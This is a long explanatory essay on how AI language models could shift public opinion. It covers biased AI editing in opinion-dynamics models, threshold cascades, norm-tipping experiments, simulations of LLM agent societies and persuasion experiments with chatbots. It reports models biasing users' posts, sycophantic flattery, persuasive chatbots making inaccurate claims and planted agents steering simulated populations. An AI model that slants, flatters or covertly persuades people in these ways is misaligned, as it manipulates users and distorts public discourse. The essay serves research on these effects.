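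Models from different families had largely similar biases, which Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest may come from training on much the same internet text. The biases in the models' edits were moderately correlated (0.41) with the opinions in their answers to direct questions, but the two didn't always match. The models' answers about atheism were positive, for example, yet their edits still tended to shift posts against it. A company that tested only its model's answers would miss this kind of bias.

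The excluded posts suggest that some of the bias comes from models misreading the text. Gemma 3 12B turned 61 per cent of the posts against feminism into posts that the classifier scored as in favour, compared with 19 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model rewrote a sarcastic tweet about melting ice, tagged as mocking a climate hoax, as an earnest call for climate action. The classifier itself was right only about 82 per cent of the time on feminism. The posts date from around 2016, and no human users decided whether to accept the edits.

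Tsirtsis and colleagues then put such an editor into the Friedkin-Johnsen model. People still mix their original opinions with what they hear from others, but the AI has now edited what they hear. In the simplest case, the edited message keeps a share m of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with the AI's fixed opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and whose opinion never changes.

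How much this moves average opinion in the end follows from a short calculation. Let B be the one-off bias, meaning the distance that a single round of editing moves the average message. Let S be the shift in people's average opinion once everything has settled. By then the opinions going into the editor have already moved by S. The editor passes on mS of that movement and adds B, so the average message has moved by mS + B. Readers give messages a weight of 1 − L, which means that S must equal (1 − L)(mS + B). Rearranging gives

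S = B × (1 − L) / (L + (1 − L)(1 − m)).

The fraction is the *amplification factor*. Its denominator is the total weight on opinions that never change, which are people's original opinions and the AI's. The less weight these opinions have, the longer a bias circulates before it dies out. The formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn, the AI edits every message and each person has the same total influence on others.

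Suppose editing preserves 90 per cent of an opinion, so m is 0.9, and the one-off bias is 0.02. At a stubbornness of 0.1, the first round moves people by 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.018. Each later round adds 81 per cent as much as the one before, because people pass on 90 per cent of what they hear and the editor preserves 90 per cent of that. The total shift is about 0.095, nearly five times the original bias. This is the same calculation as for fading, with a gain of 0.018 and a loss of 19 per cent per round. The table also covers the case where the AI edits only 60 per cent of messages, spread evenly through the population.

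| Stubbornness (L) | Amplification factor | Final shift, all messages edited | Final shift, 60 per cent edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.095 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.0125 | 0.008 |

When m is 0.9, conversation between people increases the bias only if stubbornness is below about 0.47. Above that, society ends up with less bias than the edited messages contain. If the weights in the experiment by Vande Kerckhove and colleagues also applied to political opinions, most people would be stubborn enough for the bias to shrink.

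In this model, people who never use the AI change their views as much as those who do. The AI changes only the text that readers see, not the writer's mind, and everyone reads. The effect is a pure spillover, so an experiment that compared users with non-users in the same network would show no difference, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the AI had no effect.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on the real connections among about 81,000 Twitter users. They used edits that Gemma 3 12B had actually made and let it edit the posts of 60 per cent of users. The more Gemma's edits leaned in one direction on a topic, the further average opinion moved that way. On abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were least stubborn and the two camps were nearly equal, with the AI favouring the slightly smaller one.

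The factor of 8.9 is the maximum across many combinations of settings, and because it is a ratio, it may describe the growth of something tiny. In the simple formula, a factor that high requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or lower, however much the AI edits. The formula also gives larger factors for lighter edits. At a stubbornness of 0.1, if the AI keeps 99 per cent of each opinion instead of 90, the factor rises from 4.7 to 8.3, but the one-off bias falls from 0.02 to 0.002 and the final shift from 0.095 to about 0.017.

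### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that each person keeps the same original opinion, with the same weight, forever. Friedkin and Johnsen allowed for weights that change over time but held them constant to keep the mathematics manageable. Under this assumption, the AI can't have a lasting effect. If it stopped editing, everyone's opinions would drift back to what they would have been without it, because their original opinions would still influence them.

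People may instead come to treat their latest opinion as their own. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of discussions in which the final opinions of one become the starting opinions of the next. A vote follows each discussion, and how close a person's opinion is to the result determines how stubborn they are next time. Under certain conditions, someone who starts to compromise keeps compromising. The paper doesn't include AI, but carrying opinions over in this way would make the shift in the earlier example much larger. At a stubbornness of 0.3, the AI closes about 19 per cent of the gap between average opinion and its own fixed opinion in one discussion. If each discussion started from the result of the last, five would close 65 per cent of the gap, and the shift would grow from 0.038 to 0.13 and remain after the AI was gone.

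In other simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues let people become less stubborn as the views around them moved away from their original ones, and less likely to use the AI as their own views became stronger. Under the simple formula, the first change should increase the AI's influence and the second should reduce it. The simulations showed the opposite in both cases. This may be partly because the results show where average opinion ended without subtracting where it would have ended with no AI, which also depends on how stubborn people are.

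The assumption that people always use the AI is more doubtful. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a button that improved users' posts, but it withdrew the button in 2026. People also form opinions at work and at home, where no AI edits what they hear. If the AI edits only 5 per cent of the messages that influence people, the final shift at a stubbornness of 0.3 is about 0.002, a tenth of the one-off bias. The share of communication that passes through an AI may matter more than any property of the network.

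*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people would notice the bias and correct it. In the study, 1,501 people in Britain wrote paragraphs on political issues, and Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a version for each. The writers were told to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 per cent of the time, mostly in minor ways. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 per cent of cases. Readers who did not know which version was which rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

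Most writers had said that they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. In a second study, Röttger and colleagues warned people about such distortions before they edited the text and again before they chose a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on their edits or choices. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, and people may read more carefully when their name or job depends on the text. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic became certain of something false less often, but they remained vulnerable despite reasoning perfectly. People did notice GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but that flattery was much cruder than a shift of a few points in tone.

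Partial correction would still help. If readers mentally undid half of every edit, the final shift at a stubbornness of 0.3 would fall from 0.038 to 0.021. The developer could also correct the model. Röttger and colleagues cut the added extremity by more than half by having the system choose among several drafts, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version then fell from 59 to 49 per cent. That gives a company a reason to leave the bias in.

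The added extremity also doesn't fit the formula, which treats editing as a pull towards one point. Such a pull should make opinions on at least one side more moderate. If editing often exaggerates what people think, as Röttger and colleagues' readers perceived, its effect resembles flattery, and opinions might spread further apart while the average barely moved. Real editing may both pull opinions towards one point and exaggerate them, with the balance depending on the topic.

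The formula includes only one AI. Out, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, add outside media sources, either one alone or two with opposite views. They prove that a single source that never adapts its opinion is significantly more powerful than one that does. An AI model is the kind that doesn't adapt, at least until its developer retrains it on what users like. If two AI editors with opposite biases of 0.02 handled 60 and 40 per cent of messages, the final shift at a stubbornness of 0.3 would be less than 0.008.

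But opposite biases seem to be uncommon. The model families that Tsirtsis and colleagues audited mostly leaned the same way, and Röttger and colleagues, who studied three models, found no trait that any two of them distorted significantly in opposite directions. A user who switches from one company's model to another's may be pushed in much the same direction.

Grok, the model built by Elon Musk's xAI, shows how easily an operator could change that. Users of the social network X can press a button to have Grok explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature from its published instructions and ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Of Grok's claims about the pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it, while most of its claims about the pro-life posts were supportive and only 4 per cent were opposed. Most of the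 editing models leaned towards abortion rights, so Grok would partly offset them on this issue.

The researchers traced Grok's bias to one line in its instructions telling it to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without that line, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. The test covered one topic and old posts, and another language model classified the claims. It did not measure whether reading the explanations changed anyone's mind. Still, a bias that depends on one sentence can appear or reverse overnight for everyone who uses the feature, whereas in the model the AI's opinion stays fixed until opinions settle.

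In all these versions with a fixed-strength pull, doubling the bias doubles the final shift, but people do not always respond in proportion. Someone who joins a protest only after a certain share of their friends have joined may ignore a small change in opinion, or may join because of it and lead many others to join.

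## Thresholds and cascades, in theory and in groups

Joining a protest is a yes-or-no decision, and it gets safer as the crowd grows. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, reduced such decisions to one number per person, a *threshold*, which is the share of others who must act before that person does. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 per cent waits until 80 per cent of the others have acted. Granovetter illustrated the model with riots but meant it to cover strikes, the adoption of new technologies, migration and walking out of a dull lecture as well.

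In threshold models, unlike models of gradual averaging, a push may do almost nothing or may start a *cascade*, a chain in which each person's change sets off changes in others.

### A crowd of 100

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who would each join a riot once enough others had, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else joins because everyone else needs at least two rioters.

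The two crowds differ by one point in one person's threshold. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. A crowd's behavior can therefore be a poor guide to what its members want.

Evenly spaced thresholds are contrived, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25 per cent. People join once the share already taking part reaches their threshold. With a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about 2 per cent of people start unprompted and participation stops at about 4 per cent. As the standard deviation rises, participation grows slowly to about 6 per cent, then jumps to nearly everyone when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2 points. The average threshold stays the same, but the wider spread adds a few more people with low thresholds, and they are enough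 to bring in the majority.

This could matter for flattery, which can push people apart without moving their average. If flattery spread these thresholds 5 per cent further apart, the SD would rise from 12 to 12.6, and participation would rise from 4 per cent to nearly everyone. A survey that measured only averages beforehand would have found no change. Nobody has shown that flattery affects thresholds in this way, though people who have become surer of their cause may plausibly be willing to join with fewer others taking part.

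### Near the tipping point and away from it

Suppose instead that a chatbot makes everyone slightly more willing to act, lowering each threshold by 0.034 SD, the size of the shift Velez and colleagues measured in political attitudes. With an SD of 12 points, each threshold falls by about 0.4 points. The table applies Granovetter's rule to four large populations.

| Average threshold | Taking part without the push | Taking part with the push |
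|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 25% | 4% | Nearly all |
| 30% | 0.74% | 0.83% |
| 40% | 0.04% | 0.05% |

The push tips a population only if its average threshold lies between about 24.7 and 25.1 per cent. If the average thresholds for many different behaviours were spread evenly between 5 and 45 per cent, about one behaviour in a hundred would fall in that band, and the push would make almost no visible difference to the rest. A push that built up over years to 0.5 SD would widen the band to 6 points and tip about 15 behaviours in a hundred, so whether the push persists matters as much for tipping as it does for averages.

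Even in the population that tips, participation stays near 6 per cent for a while, and the cascade takes more than forty rounds to finish. For much of that time, an observer would reasonably conclude that the push had failed.

A push may also bring forward a change that was coming anyway. If the average threshold was already falling by one point a year for other reasons, a push of 0.4 points would advance the cascade by about five months. For the chatbot to cause a lasting change that would not otherwise have happened, the population would have to be close to its tipping point and then stay there. The same push in the opposite direction would prevent a cascade, and few people would notice that a protest had been prevented.

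### Chance in small groups and large ones

The riot that depends on one person's threshold suggests that collective behaviour is close to random. Granovetter supposed that a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent and that crowds of 100 form from its residents at random. In 37 per cent of crowds, nobody has a threshold of zero and nothing happens. In another 14 per cent, one person acts and nobody else has a threshold low enough to follow. More than half of crowds produce no riot, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. Two identical cities could therefore have very different histories by chance.

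Friendships make the outcome more uncertain. Suppose a person will join a riot once half the crowd is rioting, but counts each friend as two people. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, including 15 of the person's 20 friends there, the crowd appears to be 52.5 per cent rioters, and the person joins. When Granovetter added friendships to the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, the most common result was a single rioter.

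Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that much of this unpredictability comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their model, people usually follow their thresholds but sometimes act early or hold back. For example, someone whose threshold is 10 points above current participation has about a 12 per cent chance of joining in a given round. On average, people departed from their thresholds only 3 per cent of the time.

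They drew random groups of 100 from Granovetter's bell curve of thresholds at its critical spread. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When people were slightly erratic, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was met and filled the gap that had stopped the cascade. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

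A country is more like the large group, so one person's conversation with a chatbot is very unlikely to decide whether a national cascade happens. Somebody else will soon do what that person did not. A slight shift in everyone's threshold could still matter, because Macy and Evtushenko found that erratic behaviour left a boundary between success and failure in some cases. In groups with less interest in acting, it created a new region where outcomes were hard to predict.

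### Cascades in networks

People mostly watch friends and colleagues, not a whole crowd. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) modeled people who act once a set fraction of their contacts have acted. He called a person *vulnerable* if one active contact is enough to make them act. With a threshold of 0.18, anyone with up to five contacts is vulnerable, since one in five is 0.2 but one in six is about 0.17.

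One person's change can spread across the network only if vulnerable people are well enough connected to each other. As in an epidemic, each vulnerable person who changes must, on average, pass the change on to more than one other vulnerable person. In a random network where everyone's threshold is 0.18 and people average four contacts, Watts's formula puts that average at about 1.7, so a cascade is possible. With eight contacts it falls to about 0.3 and the change dies out, because one friend is too small a share of most people's contacts to change them. With fewer than about one contact each, the network is too fragmented for a change to travel far.

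Cascades are rarest and largest just inside the upper limit. In 1,000 simulated trials on networks averaging 6.14 contacts, Watts saw only one large cascade, which spread through the whole network. The small shock that triggered it looked like all the others, and until then the network would have seemed extremely stable.

Small changes in threshold have equally uneven effects. Suppose people average six contacts. At a threshold of 0.18, each vulnerable person passes the change on to about 0.9 others, so it dies out. Lowering everyone's threshold to 0.17 has no effect, because a person with six contacts still changes only after two of them do. At 0.16, one is enough, and the figure rises to 1.7.

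Real thresholds and networks vary more than this. Watts found that cascades start more easily when people's thresholds vary more, but less easily when their number of contacts does. In his model, each shock starts with one person or a very small group. A chatbot reaches people all over a network at once, and a large enough starting group can set off a cascade where a single person never could. But the chatbot would have to get many people to act, which takes more than nudging their opinions.

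The cascade argument therefore works only under three conditions. First, people must care what others do, which they do more when deciding whether to strike, use slang or publicly support an unpopular cause than when forming private beliefs. Second, the population must already be near its tipping point. Third, the manipulations must push in the same direction, or at least share a pattern, as flattery does, because unrelated pushes cancel out here too.

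It is hard to know in advance whether a population meets these conditions. A forecaster would need to measure thresholds, including those of the few people willing to go first, precisely enough to tell a standard deviation of 12 points from one of 12.5. Surveys rarely include questions about thresholds. The direction of any change is also uncertain, because a society may be near several tipping points that lead to different outcomes.

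### Committed minorities and stubborn norms

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30, small societies in which the researchers could control the size of the push for change. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

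The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent confederates, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others had adopted it. In one pair of groups, the new name failed to spread in one but succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

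In most of their choices, people picked the name that would have paid best with roughly their last dozen partners. For large populations, this rule predicts a tipping point of 24.3 per cent, and a lower one if people have shorter memories. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, and Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. Their participants had no attachment to either name, and the experiment included only ten groups.

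Confederates who never give way are very different from people whose attitudes have shifted by 0.034 SD. A chatbot that made everyone in a population slightly more favourable to a new norm would not have created a committed 25 per cent. The experiment is a better guide to the effects of a model's fixed habits. If a model drafts a quarter of an office's messages and always uses the same term for something, it behaves much like the confederates, and colleagues who want to be understood may adopt the term.

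Changing what people want may not change what they do. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) put 1,020 people in 54 experimental societies, most with 20 members. In each period, people met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, which was meant to establish blue as the norm. Then, one after another, individuals began to earn more from green, until everyone would have been better off if the whole society switched. Anyone who failed to match their partner paid a penalty, which was highest for the first to switch to green.

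The researchers predicted the tipping point from the rewards as 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, where b is the gain from choosing the preferred colour and p is the largest possible penalty. When the gain is 14 per cent of the penalty, 43 per cent of people must switch before an ordinary member benefits from following. When the gain is 40 per cent of the penalty, the figure is 30 per cent. The model predicted that societies would abandon blue if the tipping point was below about 35 per cent and keep it otherwise, and this was correct for 96 per cent of the societies. When participants could set the penalties themselves, they set them too high and kept a norm that no longer benefited them.

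AI systems could change nearly everyone's private preferences on some matter while public behaviour stayed the same. An observer who looked only at behaviour would find no effect. If something later made it easier to be the first to act differently, behaviour could change quickly, and the observer would probably credit the later event. Andreoni and colleagues mention the gender gap in American higher education, which disappeared so quickly in the early 1970s that it surprised even experts.

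### Hit songs and false votes

People also follow others when there is no penalty for being different. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs and bands. The rest each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

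Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs took off in different worlds. Songs that visitors liked without seeing the counts rarely did very badly, and songs they disliked rarely did very well. The success of the many songs in between depended heavily on which ones a few early visitors happened to download.

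The worlds diverged because their early visitors chose independently. If one recommender had suggested the same song to the first visitors in all eight worlds, that song would probably have done well in most of them. Giving many communities the same nudge could therefore make their outcomes more alike, even when each nudge is no stronger than the chance preferences it replaces. This works best for new songs, names and fashions, where people have few settled views.

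In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a social news site over five months to receive one false upvote, one false downvote or neither. A false upvote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up, and later voters added to the lead, so final ratings were 25 per cent higher on average. A false downvote also attracted some further downvotes, but other users responded with extra upvotes, and final ratings did not reliably differ from those of untouched comments.

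People may therefore resist undeserved criticism more than undeserved praise, which is worrying if the usual fault of chatbots is too much approval. But upvoting a comment takes little effort and meets no organised opposition, whereas a political claim that spreads usually meets opponents with a reason to answer it. The experiment also measured only ratings, not whether readers came to believe the comments.

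### Societies made of language models

Researchers can't observe the same country over the same period both with and without chatbots, so some simulate societies with language models. Each *agent* is a copy of a model, often given an invented personality, that processes other agents' messages and then generates a statement of opinion.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents with nine models and a hundred pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others supported and chose a side. For almost every model and topic, the chance of choosing the first opinion fitted a single formula:

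P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here m is the first opinion's lead in the group, from −1 to 1, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. h is the model's own bias, in the same units as the lead, so a bias of 0.2 affects an agent as much as a 60 to 40 majority.

If β is above 1, a group can stay on the side its agents would not have chosen from an even start. At a β of 2, conformity can hold a group there against a bias of up to about 0.27. Agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided, but when 90 per cent started on the other side, almost every group stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups ended up favouring renewables from every starting point. Gemma groups could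 get stuck on the side they would not otherwise have chosen for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with 30 per cent for ChatGPT groups.

De Marzo and colleagues then added agents that never changed sides and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 of these agents made a group of 50 switch sides, and the group did not switch back after they were removed. On the energy question, even 225 produced no lasting change. The paper describes such attackers as small in number, but 35 agents are 41 per cent of a combined group of 85, well above the quarter that was enough in the experiments of Centola and colleagues.

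He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, found an effect with a smaller share. They based 200 simulated people on the profiles of Reddit users and added agents that argued against abortion, which most of the simulated people supported. Five or 20 such agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did, and the effect was larger with 80 and 160. When the researchers removed 80 agents after ten rounds, opinion soon returned towards its earlier path, but when they removed them after 30 rounds, the shift persisted.

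A result that is undetectable with 20 agents and detectable with 40 does not necessarily mean there is a tipping point between those numbers, since a steadily growing effect would also become detectable at some point. Other results from He and colleagues suggest that an agent's reach may matter more than the number of agents. In a population of 50, a single opposing agent that everyone could see raised opposition from 10.4 to 42.9 per cent. The topic also mattered greatly. Eighty agents raised opposition to capitalism by 33.2 percentage points and opposition to feminism by 0.5.

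### Small biases that accumulate

A group of models can also change its view without any campaign or stubborn minority. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after reading another agent's view. If every round raises a group's average confidence by the same small amount, the increases add up until confidence reaches its ceiling. At two percentage points a round, 30 rounds would take a group from 30 per cent confidence to 90 per cent.

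Dhayalkar recorded 73,080 responses from eight models and simulated 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, using rules fitted to those responses rather than live models. Groups based on four of the eight models mostly came to believe false claims, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. The density of the network connecting the agents explained almost none of the variation in final average opinion, but the wording of messages had a large effect. With one model, average confidence ended at 0.30 when messages were assertive and 0.61 when they were hedged, with everything else the same.

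Live groups of 12 agents showed the same broad pattern, with average confidence in the false claims ending at 0.73 for one model and 0.14 for another. But multiplying the average bias by the number of rounds does not always correctly predict a group's final confidence. Two models lowered their confidence in false claims very slightly on average across the test exchanges, yet groups of these models came to believe the claims. The size and direction of the bias depend on what the agents already believe, which changes over the rounds.

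Dhayalkar also added agents that stayed 95 per cent confident in a claim, whether it was true or false, to see if they could win over the rest. When such agents made up 10 per cent of the population, they shifted average confidence by at most 0.15 and mostly prevented agreement. Dhayalkar contrasts this with models of human opinion, in which a committed minority typically wins over the rest. But 10 per cent would also have been too few in the naming experiment. The AI models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones might behave differently.

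Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, asked what drives such movement. They had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control, using language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They then tried to predict the agents' opinions with different versions of the standard averaging models. Adding stubbornness or giving more weight to like-minded neighbours barely helped. Adding a pull towards one opinion, which was the same for all agents running the same language model on the same topic, cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 per cent.

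The pull toward the model's preferred opinion had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37 at each step, depending on the model and topic. The weight on an agent's starting opinion was never above 0.04. With a pull of 0.3 and no weight on starting opinions, a group closes 83 per cent of the distance to the model's preferred opinion in five steps, wherever it began. The agents influenced one another, but on some topics a formula that ignored their conversations predicted the group's opinion about as well as any other. Probine and colleagues caution that the pull may partly reflect their prompts or their way of scoring opinions, not only the models' training.

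### Why these agents cannot stand in for people

People in experiments, such as the one by Vande Kerckhove and colleagues, hold on to their own views far more than these agents do. A simulation whose agents are so easily swayed leaves out one of the main reasons a real society might resist.

Adding more agents does not solve the problem, because agents running the same model share its bias even if they have different names and occupations. That bias does not average out across a thousand agents as the errors of a thousand different people might. Such a simulation can produce a very precise estimate of the model's own tendencies.

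Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, measured how far opinion in a population of LLM agents moves without a campaign. They gave 30 agents invented ages, jobs, locations and writing styles, assigned their starting opinions and let them exchange views on eight claims. Average opinion moved by up to 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. It moved against the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism and in favour of the true claim that vaccination has reduced child deaths. The variance of opinion fell by 29 to 45 per cent on every topic. Nasim and Fay cite a comparison with real group discussions, in which role-playing models converged more than people did.

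The campaigners were also biased. When Nasim and Fay told a model to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, it argued the opposite in 97 per cent of its messages. Both sides were debunking the claim, but a researcher who relied on the assigned roles would have recorded a contest between them. About two fifths of the movement during that supposed contest would have happened with no campaign.

The built-in bias can mislead in either direction. If a simulated chatbot favours the same opinion as the model used to simulate people, the agents will seem easy to persuade because they were already moving toward that opinion. If it favours the opposite opinion, they may seem more resistant than people would be. Whether or not AI systems appear to transform public opinion in a simulation, the result is therefore weak evidence of what they would do among humans.

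The simulations are more informative about populations that actually consist of AI agents, such as teams of agents at work or the agents that post on Moltbook, a social network for them. In these populations, a shared bias is part of what researchers want to measure. If people increasingly let such agents read, write and decide for them, the agents' collective behavior could start to affect human societies directly, even though the agents are poor models of those people.

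## What one conversation does to a person

Experiments on people can show how much a chatbot changes a person's opinion, which simulated agents can't. Researchers ask participants for their opinion, randomly assign them to talk to a chatbot or do something else, and then ask again. Because the assignment is random, any reliable difference between the groups afterwards is an effect of the conversation. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, so the results show how much it can change opinions in about ten minutes under that instruction. That is probably more than a slightly biased model changes them without being told to.

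### Chatbots instructed to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to GPT-4.5 moved 10.5 points further towards the side it argued for than people who had no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word message by the same model moved people 6.9 points.

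Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) reused this design in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* and equated 3.7 points with 0.15 SD. On that basis, 10 points is about 0.4 SD, roughly twelve times the shift Velez and colleagues found in their eight-week experiment.

Differences in training affected persuasiveness more than the size of the model did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two differed only in the later stages of training. The March version appears to be the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing its sycophantic update. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell what caused the difference. A company could evidently make its model more persuasive without intending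 to.

Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points to an 8.5-point effect. This makes it easier for small effects to add up, because a biased model can move many users in the same direction without any information about them.

The most effective instruction, to use facts and evidence, added 2.3 points over simply telling the model to be persuasive. Persuading people with accurate facts would not count as manipulation, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of the effect came with false information. The experiments don't show how much of the 10 points would have remained if every claim had been true.

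In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with a campaign advertisement. Their first experiment had 12,988 American participants. One question was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A 30-to-60-second advertisement raised support for this by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. The conversations took longer than the advertisement, and the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words.

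On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's was 5.9. But a technical fault had left the advertisement blank, so the researchers took its figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. A second experiment, with 6,157 people and mostly newer models, found effects from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both experiments measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

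Choosing a candidate is different from judging a policy, but 13.5 points is well above the average effect of zero that Kalla and Broockman estimated for campaigns in American general elections. Paid participants who watch an advertisement attentively and then answer a question about it are probably easier to persuade than voters at home. If so, the 20.3 points for chatbots is probably also too high, and the experiment is a better guide to how the two methods compare than to the effect either would have in a campaign.

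In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with chatbots around the presidential elections in the United States and Poland, the Canadian federal election and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Three to five rounds of conversation shifted people's preferences and voting intentions more than political advertising usually does. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in real political settings (Nature Asia, 2025). People without that knowledge might be easier to persuade, but voters outside a study can also end the conversation.

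### How much lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the election experiments, about a third remained after more than a month. A ten-minute conversation can therefore still have some effect weeks later, though most of it is gone by then.

A single follow-up can't show how long the remaining shift will last. If the shift keeps shrinking by the same share every month, less than 1 per cent of it will be left after six months. But most of the loss may come in the first few days, and the remaining 39 per cent or so may last for years. The difference matters when pushes are repeated. With steady fading, the total effect of daily pushes of 0.01 SD would level off at about 0.3 SD. If 39 per cent of each push were permanent, the total would pass 1 SD within a year, provided every push worked as well as the first.

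One small experiment found that the effect of a conversation did not fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. For another four, they talked to a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

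The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint of 5, and for strictness when the rating was below 5. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and were at 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Low ratings, which only 26 of them had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. The further change over the two weeks was too small to distinguish from chance.

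The design makes these results hard to interpret. People who give an unusually high or low rating one day tend to give a more moderate one next time, whatever happens in between, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Since the first rating determined which way the chatbot argued, this effect would look like successful persuasion. Ratings in the neutral conversations stayed stable, but they started at an average of about 5.5, so they had little room to move towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. However, people's views on how severely to punish the same acts did not change consistently, which would be odd if their moral values had changed. The experiment is a good reason to run a larger one, but it is weak evidence that moral persuasion lasts longer than political persuasion.

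### From opinion to action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. Its two experiments involved 14,779 adults in Britain, some of whom took part in both. The comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and submitted their name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, average support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

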